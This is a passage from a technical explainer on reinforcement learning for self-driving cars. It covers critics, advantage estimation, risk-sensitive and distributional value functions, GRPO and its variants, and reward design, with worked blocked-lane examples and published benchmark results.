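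If each decision is scored by the return of the whole manoeuvre, its score also includes the effects of the other 249 decisions. Discounting reduces this noise, but with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at the end of the merge has only 8% of its full weight in the return from the first decision.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced, gives the developer a second way to control this. It starts from the critic's surprise at each step:

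$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the drive ends at that step, $V(s_{t+1})$ counts as zero. The surprise is positive when the reward and the new situation are together better than the critic predicted. GAE adds up the later surprises and gives less weight to distant ones:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the estimate uses only the next step and relies on the critic for everything after it, so it has little variance but is biased if the critic is wrong. At 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the discounted rewards minus $V(s_t)$. Errors in the critic then cause no bias, but the estimate includes all the noise of the drive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 0.95 as a common choice.

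Suppose the car pulls out and crashes three seconds later, and the critic did not predict the crash until it happened. The surprise is about −1,000 and comes 30 steps after the decision. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it lowers the estimated advantage of pulling out by about 740 if $\lambda$ is 1, by about 159 if $\lambda$ is 0.95, and not at all if $\lambda$ is 0.

With $\lambda$ set to 0.95, a surprise shrinks to less than a hundred-thousandth of its size over 250 steps. The failure can then affect the first decision only through the critic, which must learn to predict it from earlier and earlier positions. If the critic learns this slowly, the policy will keep making the same early mistake even though every attempt fails. Lowering $\lambda$ to reduce noise therefore helps only to the extent that the critic is accurate, and it is least likely to be accurate about rare crashes.

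### Other road users

Very different futures can follow the same observation. In Cai and Hsu's model, every nearby road user has an intended route and may or may not be paying attention. Sensors can't detect intention or attention, so LeTS-Drive has to infer both from how each road user has moved so far.

In the blocked lane, pulling out ended in a crash once in a hundred times. Suppose those crashes happen exactly when the oncoming driver is distracted. Pulling out is then worth 15 if the driver is attentive and −1,003 if not. A critic whose inputs don't distinguish the two cases will predict 4.8, which is the correct average but wrong for either driver. Outcomes will vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of about 101, and more training won't reduce the critic's error.

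A few seconds of history can help the critic judge whether a driver is attentive, because an attentive driver may already have slowed down. LeTS-Drive's networks receive the current traffic and three earlier frames. But history can't show whether a driver will look away a moment after the car pulls out.

Most value methods rely on the Markov assumption, which is that the present state and action contain everything needed to predict the next state. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that other drivers break this assumption, and they prove that the policy gradient is still correct without it. A value can also be defined without it, but that value depends on the entire history of the drive. They found the advantage more complicated to estimate in this case, and they used a simpler baseline in their experiments.

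Other drivers also react to the car. If oncoming drivers usually brake when the car edges out, pulling out is worth more than if they didn't. A critic trained in a simulator learns the value of driving among simulated people, so any error in how they behave affects its predictions. Cai and Hsu acknowledge this problem for LeTS-Drive. One version trains its policy on rewards from the traffic simulator, but its value network still learns from the planner's simplified model of other road users.

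### A changing policy

The value of a state depends on what the car will do next, so it changes whenever the policy does. Suppose the policy learns to wait for wider gaps, so that pulling out ends in a crash once in a thousand times instead of once in a hundred. The true value of pulling out rises from 4.8 to about 14. Until the critic learns the new value, its estimate is too low, so ordinary attempts look better than they should and the update pushes the policy too strongly towards pulling out.

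The critic's training target also includes its own prediction, $V(s_{t+1})$, which stands in for the rewards from the rest of the drive, so an error in one state's value can spread to the states before it. Developers often compute the target with a second, slowly updated copy of the critic, which makes the target steadier but more out of date. *Consistency Policy with Categorical Critic for Autonomous Driving* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the bias in critics trained on squared error to targets that move during training.

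### Averages that hide the danger

A critic normally predicts a single number, the average return. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained several critics together for fast off-road driving, and each predicted a probability for every range of returns. In one simulated drive that ended with the car rolling over, only one critic gave the rollover a noticeable probability shortly before it happened, while the average predicted return across the group stayed high.

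In an invented example, a drive returns 15 if it goes well and 0 if the car rolls over. Four critics predict that the drive will go well, and a fifth gives a rollover a 50% chance. On average, they give a rollover a 10% chance and still predict a return of 13.5.

RACER trains its policy on the worst outcomes instead of the average. It uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return within a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the worst 10%, the five critics give a CVaR of 0. Disagreement between critics lowers the CVaR, so the policy avoids unfamiliar actions as well as those with a known risk.

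CVaR can also correct for a penalty that is too small. When the collision penalty in the blocked lane was only 100, pulling out had an average return of 13.8, compared with 8 for waiting. All the crashes fall in the worst tenth of attempts and make up 10% of it, so the CVaR of pulling out is 0.1 × (−103) + 0.9 × 15, or 3.2, and a policy that maximises CVaR would wait.

Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which uses ordinary critics, over 250,000 simulated steps. They averaged the results over five training runs and counted every rollover during training as a failure.

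| Method | Failures, flat ground | Final speed, flat ground | Failures, bumpy ground | Final speed, bumpy ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 m/s | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 m/s | 100 | 4.59 m/s |
| RACER without its measures of the critics' uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 m/s | 165 | 4.60 m/s |
| RACER without its limits on early speed | 108 | 6.92 m/s | 152 | 4.67 m/s |

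RACER limits the car's speed early on, until its critics predict that going faster is safe. Its cars rolled over less than SAC's and still ended up faster. Stachowicz and Levine suspect that failures distort critics trained on squared error, which would limit how well the car drives the rest of the time. On a real one-tenth-scale car, RACER had two failures in training and SAC had four, too few to conclude much.

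Averaging over the worst tenth of outcomes can multiply the weight of a crash by at most ten. For a crash on one trip in 100,000, this is no better than making the penalty ten times larger. A smaller share would give crashes more weight, but RACER's performance fell sharply when the share was 5% or less. Stachowicz and Levine say RACER doesn't provide the safety constraint that a full-sized self-driving car would need.

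### Predicting a range of returns

A critic can predict returns as a bell curve, which is easy to work with but describes rare disasters badly. For the 10 km trip, a bell curve with the right average and spread would make a return above +31,600 as likely as one below −31,600, although no trip can return more than 100. In RACER's comparison, an earlier method that combined CVaR with a bell curve trained unstably and performed poorly.

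A bell curve may still be useful as a rough measure of confidence. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to decide whether a car should follow a policy learned from human corrections or one that learned by itself. For the first policy, the critic learns a value of +1 for the action the human chose and −1 for the action the human overrode, so training this policy needs no reward.

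Fang and colleagues divide the range of possible values into bins and train the critic to predict a probability for each. They spread each target over neighbouring bins, so a noisy target shifts the prediction less than it would under squared error. In the MetaDrive simulator, their policy reached its destination on 81% of test drives with this critic and on 33% with an ordinary critic.

This may overstate the benefit. The result for the ordinary critic is identical to the paper's result for SAC, including the spread between runs, so it may not come from a separate test. A closer comparison is probably an earlier method with a similar policy and an ordinary critic, which succeeded on 30% of drives. The new policy still crashed on 17.5% of drives, mostly in situations with a lot of interaction with other cars.

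The test also used a crash penalty of only 5, when the car earned about 1 for every metre. By the break-even rule, this allows a crash every five metres. A realistic penalty would require much wider bins. If 100 bins covered the range from −10 million to 100, each would be about 100,000 wide, and the difference between arriving safely and staying parked would be only a thousandth of a bin.

### Separate values for safety and progress

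Cai and Hsu avoid this mismatch in size by splitting the value in two. One part predicts the penalties for slow or jerky driving, and the other predicts the penalties for collisions. Rewards add up, so the values do too:

$$V(s) = V_{\text{driving}}(s) + V_{\text{collision}}(s)$$

The network learns each part of the value separately, and the planner chooses actions by the total. Because the collision part is often exactly zero, the network first predicts whether it is nonzero and then how large it is. A crash in the data no longer distorts the estimate of ordinary driving.

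LeTS-Drive performed well with this design, but the paper's ablation test removes a different component, so the test doesn't show how much the split contributed. *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving* (2025) also separates safety from general performance, and it credits the separation with making its policy put more emphasis on safety. Over six training runs, its method earned more reward than the alternatives, and its reward varied less. The method also changes how the car explores, which could account for part of the gain.

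Collisions are just as rare after the split, so the collision part is still hard to learn. With a penalty of 10 million, if the predicted chance of a crash is off by one in 100,000, the value is off by 100, which is as much as the car earns for the whole trip.

### More danger in training

A simulator can create dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. *ScenePilot* (2026) uses one to train a network that predicts risk, because collisions are too rare in normal traffic. A second policy controls the scenario and learns to cause hazardous encounters. It ran for 50,000 steps in each of eight scenarios while the risk network trained on the results. The network also uses a slowly updated target and a potential-based hint that depends on distance.

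Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, train a driving policy against an adversary that disturbs it. The adversary can make only a limited number of disturbances and learns to make them when they are most likely to cause a crash. The driving policy learns to balance safety with efficiency.

If dangerous situations are too common in training, the critic learns the wrong average. Suppose half of the oncoming drivers in the simulator are distracted instead of one in a hundred. Pulling out then appears to be worth −494, and the car may stop passing vans. The developer can correct this by weighting each result by its real frequency divided by its frequency in training. Attempts with distracted drivers get a weight of 0.02 and the others 1.98. The average is 4.8 again, and the standard deviation falls from 101 to about 25, so the critic needs about a seventeenth as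 many attempts.

The correction works only if the developer knows that one real driver in a hundred is distracted. If the true figure is two in a hundred, pulling out is worth −5.4. Liu and Feng add that the variance of such weighted estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most tests of this kind involve short scenes with few other road users.

### A short search before the critic

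A car can rely less on the critic by simulating its next few moves. Three times a second, LeTS-Drive chooses among nine combinations of lane and acceleration. Searching ten decisions ahead would mean checking about 3.5 billion sequences, before counting what the other drivers might do. LeTS-Drive searches fewer decisions ahead and uses the critic's prediction for everything after them.

One version of LeTS-Drive added learned values and a learned policy to the original planner. With new crowds at the intersection where it had trained, it had a near miss on 0.57% of time steps, compared with 1% for the original planner, and earned a higher total reward. It also drove more slowly, at 2.74 metres per second instead of 3.53, which probably explains part of the safety gain.

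A search can also make the critic's mistakes more harmful, because it favours actions whose value the critic overestimates. LeTS-Drive computes lower and upper limits for the value at the end of each search path and clips the critic's prediction to that range. When Cai and Hsu removed the clipping, the planner became too optimistic, seldom slowed down, and had more near misses throughout training.

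*DriveZero* (2026) uses the critic in a similar way after training with PPO. While the car drives, the system samples several actions, simulates each for a short time, and adds the critic's value to the simulated rewards. If another action scores higher than the policy's first choice, the system may switch to it. This is meant for situations unlike those in training, but the critic's predictions may also be less reliable in those situations.

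### Fewer decisions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shorten the horizon by arranging decisions in a hierarchy. In the double merge, the car first decides whether to change lane and whether to go, push towards the gap or stay. It then chooses to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Finally, it decides for each nearby car whether to give way, go first or keep its distance.

The car can make the high-level choices about once a second instead of ten times a second. After it has committed to a lane change, it can use stretches of two or three seconds to learn how to treat the other cars. Each part of the policy then learns from roughly 25 decisions instead of 250, which makes its updates less noisy.

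Somebody has to design the hierarchy to suit the manoeuvre. A car that reconsiders a lane change once a second travels 16 metres between decisions at the speed of the merge, unless the designer adds a rule for abandoning the plan early. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained such a policy in simulation, using private software and data. They describe the result as a demonstration and didn't compare it with other methods.

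### Hard limits outside the network

They deal with rare crashes mainly by taking collision avoidance out of the learned policy. The network chooses a speed, a lateral position on the road, and which cars to let through. A conventional planner then looks for the path that best matches these choices, rejecting any that leaves the road or comes too close to where another vehicle is expected to be at about the same time.

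The learned part no longer needs an enormous collision penalty. If its rewards stay between −1 and 1, the variance of the return can't exceed 1, compared with a billion for the 10 km trip. Training can focus on comfort and on negotiating with other drivers, where feedback is more frequent.

The planner checks its path against predicted movements, so a path that meets every constraint can still end in a crash if an oncoming driver swerves unexpectedly, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the constraints always ensure safety. The paths in their experiments also cover only one second. A car travelling at 16 metres per second needs about two seconds to stop even under hard braking, so a one-second path can be free of collisions and still leave the car with no safe way to continue.

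## Training without a critic

In PPO, the critic estimates the result that an action has to beat. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy instead produces several plans for the same scene, and a plan counts as good if it scores above the group's average.

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 to train DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics. The model writes several answers to each problem and learns from how their scores compare, without a critic. A critic for a language model is usually about as large as the model itself, so dropping it saves a lot of memory and computing.

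The method suits a planner that outputs the next few seconds of driving at once. The whole plan is one decision, and a rule such as PDMS gives it one score, so the credit doesn't have to be divided among 250 separate decisions. A program can also score sixteen plans for the same recording, whereas a real car can take only one path past the van.

### From scores to an update

Training repeats four steps.

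1. The policy samples $G$ plans for one scene $s$, often 8 or 16.

2. A reward function gives each plan $\tau_i$ a score $r_i$.

3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation:
$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \delta}$$
The tiny constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero.

4. The policy makes plans with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. With $\rho_i$ for the plan's new probability divided by its old one, it maximises
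$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The clip comes from PPO and the KL penalty from preference training.

The ratio $\rho_i$ requires the probability of a finished plan, which is hard to calculate for a diffusion planner. Such a planner turns random noise into a path over many small steps. *Drive As You Like* (Fan, Luo et al., 2025) estimates the probability by sampling paths from the old and new policies and fitting a bell curve to each set. In the blocked-lane example, a bell curve fits the paths badly if half of them wait and half go round, because it peaks at a path in between. Other planners use the probabilities of the individual steps, which they can calculate exactly.

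Fan and colleagues use GRPO to give one planner several driving styles, such as aggressive and comfortable. The reward for each style is a weighted sum of speed, acceleration, jerk and following distance. Only following distance relates directly to safety, so the planner relies mostly on what it learned by imitation to avoid collisions. To preserve those skills, training changes only the output layer for the chosen style.

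Driving researchers took up GRPO in 2025. AlphaDrive applied it to a vision-language model that chooses high-level manoeuvres. *LaViPlan* (Oh, 2025) applied it to another that writes a path as 20 points on a photograph of road works. The reward increased as the path came closer to the recorded one, with a further reward for correct formatting. On the harder scenes, the average error was 4.83% of the image size, down from 5.66% for the same model trained only by imitation.

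That reward only measures similarity to a recording, so it has the same weakness as imitation. Many later systems use a benchmark's score as the reward. Yang and colleagues name PDMS and EPDMS as common choices.

### Two groups of four plans

Suppose four plans for the blocked lane score 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, and the first hits the oncoming car. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.367. On an empty road, four other plans score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, with a mean of 0.9025 and a standard deviation of 0.0043.

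| Scores | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages without dividing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | −1.63, 0, +0.82, +0.82 | −0.6, 0, +0.3, +0.3 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.0025, −0.0025, −0.0025, +0.0075 |

GRPO gives the plan that gained 0.01 on the empty road an advantage of +1.73, about twice that of each of the two best plans in the blocked lane, so the policy learns more from a trivial improvement than from avoiding a crash.

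Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same total influence, because the squares of the advantages always add up to $G$, the number of plans in the group. If all the plans but one score the same, the advantage of the odd one out has magnitude $\sqrt{G-1}$, whether its score differs because of a crash or by only a hundredth of a point.

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant from language-model research, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A plan that scores 0.9 in the blocked lane then has 40 times the advantage of the plan that gained 0.01.

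Subtracting the mean is harmless. A plan's own score is part of the group's mean, so

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(r_i - \text{mean of the other plans}\big)$$

The policy samples the other plans independently, so comparing a plan with them adds no bias. On average, the first update on a batch points in the direction that raises the expected score. When $G$ is 4, this update is a quarter smaller than it would otherwise be. Dividing by the standard deviation then multiplies each scene's update by a different number. In the groups above, that number is 2.7 for the blocked lane and 231 for the empty road, so the empty road counts 85 times as much as it should relative to the blocked lane.

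If all the plans in a group score exactly the same, every advantage is zero under both methods, so the policy learns nothing from the scene, even if all the plans crashed.

### When every plan scores the same

Identical scores become more common as a policy improves. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case for a model trained to answer questions about driving scenes. The model gave a group of eight answers to each question, and the reward depended mainly on whether an answer was right. The average reward rose from −2.75 to +2.75 over 500 updates. By then, the answers within each group in the training log all had the same score, and the model had stopped learning from them.

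The paper suggests giving questions about hazards a larger weight. This wouldn't help if all eight answers were wrong, because their scores would still be equal after weighting. When the scores differ, dividing by their standard deviation would cancel most of the weight. The paper's other suggestion, a continuous reward, is more promising because it could give partly correct answers different scores.

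Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SCORP*, sort groups by their spread before using them. Their system plans for several connected cars at once and trains in a simulator where other traffic reacts. If the cars are barely moving, the sampled plans all score about the same. The rule, which they call a variance gate, depends on the standard deviation of the group's scores:

- **Close to zero:** discard the group.
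- **Small:** subtract the mean but don't divide, because the differences may be noise and dividing would magnify them.
- **Large:** subtract the mean and divide, as in ordinary GRPO.

With invented thresholds of 0.01 and 0.1, the gate would discard the group from the empty road and treat the group from the blocked lane normally. But it also makes the advantage jump at the upper threshold. A plan one standard deviation above the mean gets an advantage of about 0.1 if the spread is just below that threshold, and about 1 if it is just above.

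SCORP improved the main safety measures by 10% to 28% and the efficiency measures by 2% to 7% compared with several open-source planners. It also has a new planning network and a reward based on collisions, road departures and progress at every step, so these figures don't measure how much the gate alone contributed.

### Hard scenes that count too little

The bias towards easy scenes matters most when the policy still has a lot to learn. In *NoRD*, Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to imitate 80,000 NAVSIM samples, less than half as many as a comparable system used. They also left out the written reasoning that such models often learn to produce before a plan. Imitation alone gave a PDMS of 76.66, and training with GRPO raised it only to 77.18.

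To find out why, they sampled eight plans for each training scene. On simple stretches of road, nearly all the plans scored well. In a few very difficult scenes, nearly all scored close to zero. In most scenes, the average fell between these extremes and the scores varied widely. In a sharp turn, for example, some plans completed the turn and others left the road or hit something.

The policy had the most to gain in those scenes, but their average scores stayed about the same throughout GRPO training, while more and more of the easy scenes approached a perfect score. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so dividing by the standard deviation at least doubles every advantage, but it enlarges the advantages far more in easy scenes, where scores vary less.

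The policy trained with Dr. GRPO reached a PDMS of 85.62. It scored higher than the GRPO version on every part of PDMS except progress, and it learned sharp turns and lane changes that the GRPO version got wrong. The Dr. GRPO run also had no KL penalty and used a clip with unequal upper and lower limits, so part of the gain may come from those settings if the GRPO run didn't share them.

Ordinary GRPO can work well when it starts from a better-trained model. Rawal and colleagues cite AutoVLA, which gained 9% from GRPO after imitating more than 212,000 samples with written reasoning. AutoVLA's final PDMS was 89.1, still higher than NoRD's.

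SCORP's gate should reduce the same bias, because it doesn't enlarge the small differences in easy scenes. Dr. GRPO is simpler because it has no thresholds to choose, but an occasional group with very large differences can dominate a batch.

### Sixteen ways to wait

GRPO can compare only the plans that the policy samples. A policy trained on one recorded path per scene tends to produce slight variations on that path. If the recorded driver waited behind the van, all sixteen plans in the group may wait too, and comparing them won't show whether going round would have been better.

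Habits from earlier training can survive GRPO too. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping their speed. Some models first had to write how the accident could have been avoided, which made them favour caution even after GRPO. One of these models was right in 41.9% of the cases that called for stopping, compared with 17.9% for a version trained without the exercise. In cases that called for keeping speed, it was right 42.4% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the other version.

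Training can keep using expert driving to add information that the samples lack. Yang and colleagues describe PaIR-Drive, which runs imitation learning in parallel with reinforcement learning. The expert can then show the policy a manoeuvre that it would rarely have tried on its own.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, changed the sampling instead. Before building their method, DIAL, they measured how much the lack of variety held policies back. For each scene in Waymo's end-to-end dataset, they sampled up to 128 plans and kept the one with the highest RFS, the score based on paths that people rated. This test shows whether the policy ever produces a good plan, but a car couldn't choose its plan this way on the road, because nobody would have rated paths for it.

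The human drivers' paths scored 8.13 on average. Four existing policies scored lower, even counting only the best of 128 plans, though an earlier planner called RAP reached 8.5 with the best of 64. More training on comparisons between a policy's plans can't do much if there are no good plans among them.

DIAL therefore gives the planner an intent, which specifies the kind of manoeuvre to produce. There are eight intents: cruise, accelerate, decelerate, turn left, turn right, change lane left, change lane right and make a U-turn. Simple rules label each recorded path with an intent based on its shape and speed. During imitation learning, DIAL sometimes hides the label, so the network learns to plan both with and without an intent. When generating a plan, DIAL combines the two predictions to make the requested manoeuvre more distinct, a technique called classifier-free guidance.

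With intents, the best of about eight plans already matched the human paths, even when the program picked one intent at random for each scene. Spreading 128 plans evenly across all eight intents raised the best score to 9.14.

In the GRPO stage, the planner samples two plans for each intent and compares all 16. For the blocked lane, the group includes plans that slow down and plans that move left, so the planner can learn from their rewards which is better. When the car drives, a small classifier picks one intent from the camera images, and the planner generates a single path.

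### Changing the reward to stop gaming

Lu and colleagues identified two ways to get a high RFS without driving well. RFS checks the car's position only after 3 and 5 seconds, so a plan can deviate in between. It also takes the best match among up to three rated paths, so a policy can learn to match whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy.

For training, they check the position every second from 1 to 5 and replace the best match with a weighted sum. At each checked time $a$, the reward is

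$$\tilde R_a = \sum_p w_p\, y_p\, d_{p,a}, \qquad w_p = \frac{e^{\kappa y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\kappa y_q}}$$

Here $y_p$ is the rating of path $p$, and $d_{p,a}$ is 1 if the plan is within tolerance of that path and falls towards 0 outside it. The weights $w_p$ depend only on the ratings, so the policy can't change them by moving its plan. The constant $\kappa$, which is 0.3 in the main version, controls how strongly the reward favours the top-rated path.

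Suppose the three ratings are 10, 6 and 4, and the paths are far apart, so the weights are 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11. A plan that matches the best path gets 6.8, and one that matches the second-best gets only 1.2. Ordinary RFS would give them 10 and 6 before applying its floor of 4, so the new reward gives much less reason to settle for the second-best path.

The weighted sum may also have a loophole. If the paths rated 10 and 6 run close together, a plan within tolerance of both gets 8.1, while a plan that follows only the better one gets 6.8. Training would then reward the policy for drifting towards the worse path.

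Lu and colleagues trained on 338 rated recordings and tested on another 100 with the ordinary RFS. Every GRPO run in the table sampled 16 plans per scene.

| Intents in each group | Training reward | Best RFS on test scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (imitation only) | None | 7.696 |
| Intent of the top-rated path | Altered RFS | 7.728 |
| Intent of the recorded driver | Altered RFS | 7.783 |
| Intent picked by the classifier | Altered RFS | 7.864 |
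| One random intent | Altered RFS | 7.992 |
| All eight | Ordinary RFS | 7.990 |
| All eight | Altered RFS | 8.211 |

Using all eight intents in each group and changing the reward both helped. With only one of these changes, the best score was about 7.99. GRPO-style training on the same recordings improved the four existing policies by 0.04 to 0.32, compared with a gain of 0.515 for DIAL.

Variety within the group seems to matter more than picking the right intent, since a random intent worked better than the intent of the top-rated path. Using more than two plans per intent didn't help. One plan gave 7.962, three gave 8.094 and four gave 8.033.

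Most of the gain from the new reward came from the weighted sum. A version with only this change scored 8.147, while checking the path at more points in time without it scored 7.965, slightly less than ordinary RFS did. But the test checks only the positions at 3 and 5 seconds, so it couldn't show whether the extra checks had improved the rest of the path.

All the single-intent policies got worse after reaching their best score. In the run that used the classifier's choice, the score on the training scenes kept rising while the test score fell. Lu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, but a policy that had memorised features of the 338 training scenes would show the same pattern.

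The test scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues also used those 100 recordings to choose when to stop training. They acknowledge that the set of rated recordings is small and that eight handwritten intents may not cover unusual manoeuvres. For example, a driver who edges out to see past the van and then pulls back in doesn't clearly fit any of the eight.

### Separate scores for separate aims

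Even a varied group can give the policy a vague signal if a single reward combines several aims. Under PDMS, creeping forward behind the van scored 0.667 and passing close in front of the oncoming car scored 0.583. The first plan is too slow and the second is unsafe, but the reward shows only a difference of 0.083.

One way to keep this information is to standardise each term of the score separately and add the results. But this can undo the safety gates. Suppose three plans wait and make 20% of the possible progress, while a fourth makes full progress and crashes. After standardisation, the fourth plan gets −1.73 for collisions and +1.73 for progress. With equal weights, these cancel, whereas PDMS would give that plan a score of zero.

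Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HAD*, avoid this by keeping the aims apart for longer. Their planner picks a few broad manoeuvres and generates a set of similar paths around each. For every metric $m$, such as avoiding collisions, the network has a separate output that assigns a probability $p_j^{(m)}$ to each path $j$ in the set. Training maximises

$$J = \sum_m \alpha^{(m)} \sum_j p_j^{(m)}\, \bar r_j^{(m)}$$

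where $\bar r_j^{(m)}$ is the path's standardised score on that metric and $\alpha^{(m)}$ is a fixed weight. The collision output learns only from collision scores, so good progress can't cancel a crash there. The planner combines the outputs when it chooses a path, using a formula modelled on PDMS, so a bad collision score can still outweigh the rest.

HAD scored 90.2 on PDMS and 88.6 on EPDMS. The EPDMS score is 2.3 points above the best earlier result the paper cites. These results also reflect the new way of generating paths, so they don't isolate the effect of separate scores. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and dividing by the spread still exaggerates tiny differences within each metric.

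The system also saves time by scoring a large library of paths in advance, instead of running a simulation for each new path during training. Each new path gets the scores of the library path nearest to it, so a path that clips the van's mirror could get the scores of one that just misses it.

### Rare crashes in small groups

None of these methods can learn from a crash that doesn't occur in training. Suppose a simulator randomly sets whether the oncoming driver is distracted, and in each group of sixteen runs the car tries to pull out in eight and waits in the other eight. If one attempt in a hundred ends in a crash, about 92% of such groups contain no crash.

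Under the invented reward from the blocked-lane example, waiting returns 8, a safe pass returns 15 and a crash returns −1,003. In a group without a crash, GRPO gives each pass an advantage of +1 and each wait −1. In a group with one crash, the crash gets −3.87, each of the seven safe passes gets +0.27, and each wait gets +0.24.

The advantages of the attempts to pull out total +8 in a group without a crash and about −2 in a group with one. Groups without a crash are about twelve times as common as groups with exactly one. The policy therefore learns to pull out, even though waiting has the higher average return. Raising the collision penalty to 10 million would hardly change this, because no plan in a group of 16 can get an advantage below −3.87.

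Dr. GRPO gets the direction right on average. Without the division, the total for pulling out is +28 in a group without a crash and −481 in a group with one, which averages to about −13 over many groups. But the policy depends on a few groups with very large advantages. This is the same noise that rare crashes add to a critic's training data.

Even large groups wouldn't help on recorded benchmarks such as NAVSIM. The other cars follow the recording, so every copy of the same plan gets the same score.

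GRPO also inherits any fault in the reward, such as a weight on progress that makes the close pass score higher than waiting.

### One score for the whole plan

Dropping the critic also removes the estimate of what happens after a plan ends. If a four-second plan ends with the self-driving car beside the van, and the oncoming car is still far enough away to pass the time-to-collision check, the plan loses no PDMS points for ending there.

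A single score for a whole plan can't show which parts were good or bad. NoRD builds each four-second plan from eight half-second movements. If the last one hits a parked car, all eight get the same negative advantage, including any that were sensible. Over many samples, the sensible movements should also appear in successful plans, but learning which ones they are this way takes more data.

The problem grows when the output includes more than a path. *Focus Drive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that can first describe an important object and mark it in the image, and then outputs its planned action and the positions it will drive through. The reward for the whole output is the path's PDMS, so if the model picks out the wrong object but still produces a good path, training reinforces the mistaken description too.

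SCORP has a similar difficulty across vehicles, because it averages the reward over all the cars it controls. If one of five cars crashes, the joint plan gets a lower score, but that score doesn't show whose path was at fault.

CRAFT is an attempt to assign credit more finely using counterfactual advantages, which compare what happened with what would have happened if the car had done something else. Suppose the car edges out from behind the van, sees the oncoming car, and brakes too late. A single score penalizes both decisions. A simulator could replay the scene once with earlier braking and once without edging out to estimate how much each decision worsened the result.

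Yang and colleagues keep CRAFT's updates stable by penalising the policy for moving away from a slowly updated average of its own earlier versions. The average changes as the policy improves, so the policy can gradually move further from its starting point than it could with a fixed reference. CRAFT applies this penalty in situations the policy reached through its own driving, which may include mistakes that no recorded driver made.

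Like a critic trained in a simulator, such a replay is only as reliable as the simulated drivers in it.

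## When a simple reward and a critic are enough

Much of the case against written rewards and critics comes from systems that trained on fairly little data. Older driving systems trained PPO for 1 to 10 million steps, using rewards that added up many terms. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) kept PPO and its critic but simplified the reward and trained for 300 million steps. Their planner beat every purely learned planner they tested it against in two simulators.

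### Paying only for progress

The reward at each step is

$$r_t = \mathrm{RC}_t \times \prod_i p_{i,t} \; - \; T$$

$\mathrm{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in that step, so these add up to 100 over a whole route. Each $p_{i,t}$ is a soft penalty between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward for progress.

| Soft penalty | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Opposite lane or pavement | 0 |
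| Distance from the lane's centre | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 to 0 as the excess grows from 0 to 8 km/h |
| Time to collision | 0.5 if the car is on course to hit something within a second |
| Comfort | Falls to 0.5 if the car breaks all six comfort limits |

The drive ends if the car hits anything, leaves the road, runs a red light or a stop sign, strays more than 30 metres from the route, or stands still for 90 seconds. The terminal penalty $T$ is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for the rest.

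In the blocked-lane case, a car that crosses the centre line for 20 metres of a one-kilometre route loses 2 points and then earns points normally again. If it stays behind a van that never moves, the drive ends after 90 seconds and the car loses the points for the rest of the route. A close pass loses more points than a careful one, because the time-to-collision penalty lasts for the next 50 seconds.

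Jaeger and colleagues followed three principles in designing their reward. The total reward is finite, so the car can't keep earning it by repeating the same behavior. The reward specifies what the car should achieve, without using a rule-based planner to specify how. A drive that earns the highest possible reward also earns the highest possible benchmark score.

The first principle rules out a loophole in the reward of Roach, a 2021 system that also used PPO. Roach's reward compares the car's speed, position and direction with targets from handwritten rules. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red. Many stopped doing this with more training, but one fully trained policy still slowed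 from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 after passing it.

CaRL's reward follows the second principle only in part. By Knox and colleagues' standard, its penalty for leaving the centre of the lane is a hint about how to drive. Without the penalty, the policy learned to drive but ignored lanes. In nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues had to let the car move half a metre off centre without penalty, because parked cars can make it sensible to drive there.

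### Larger batches

PPO splits its experience into mini-batches and makes one update from each. Jaeger and colleagues trained policies with both rewards and two mini-batch sizes, and compared their driving scores in CARLA. Each score is the average of five training runs.

| Reward | 256 steps per mini-batch | 1,024 steps per mini-batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
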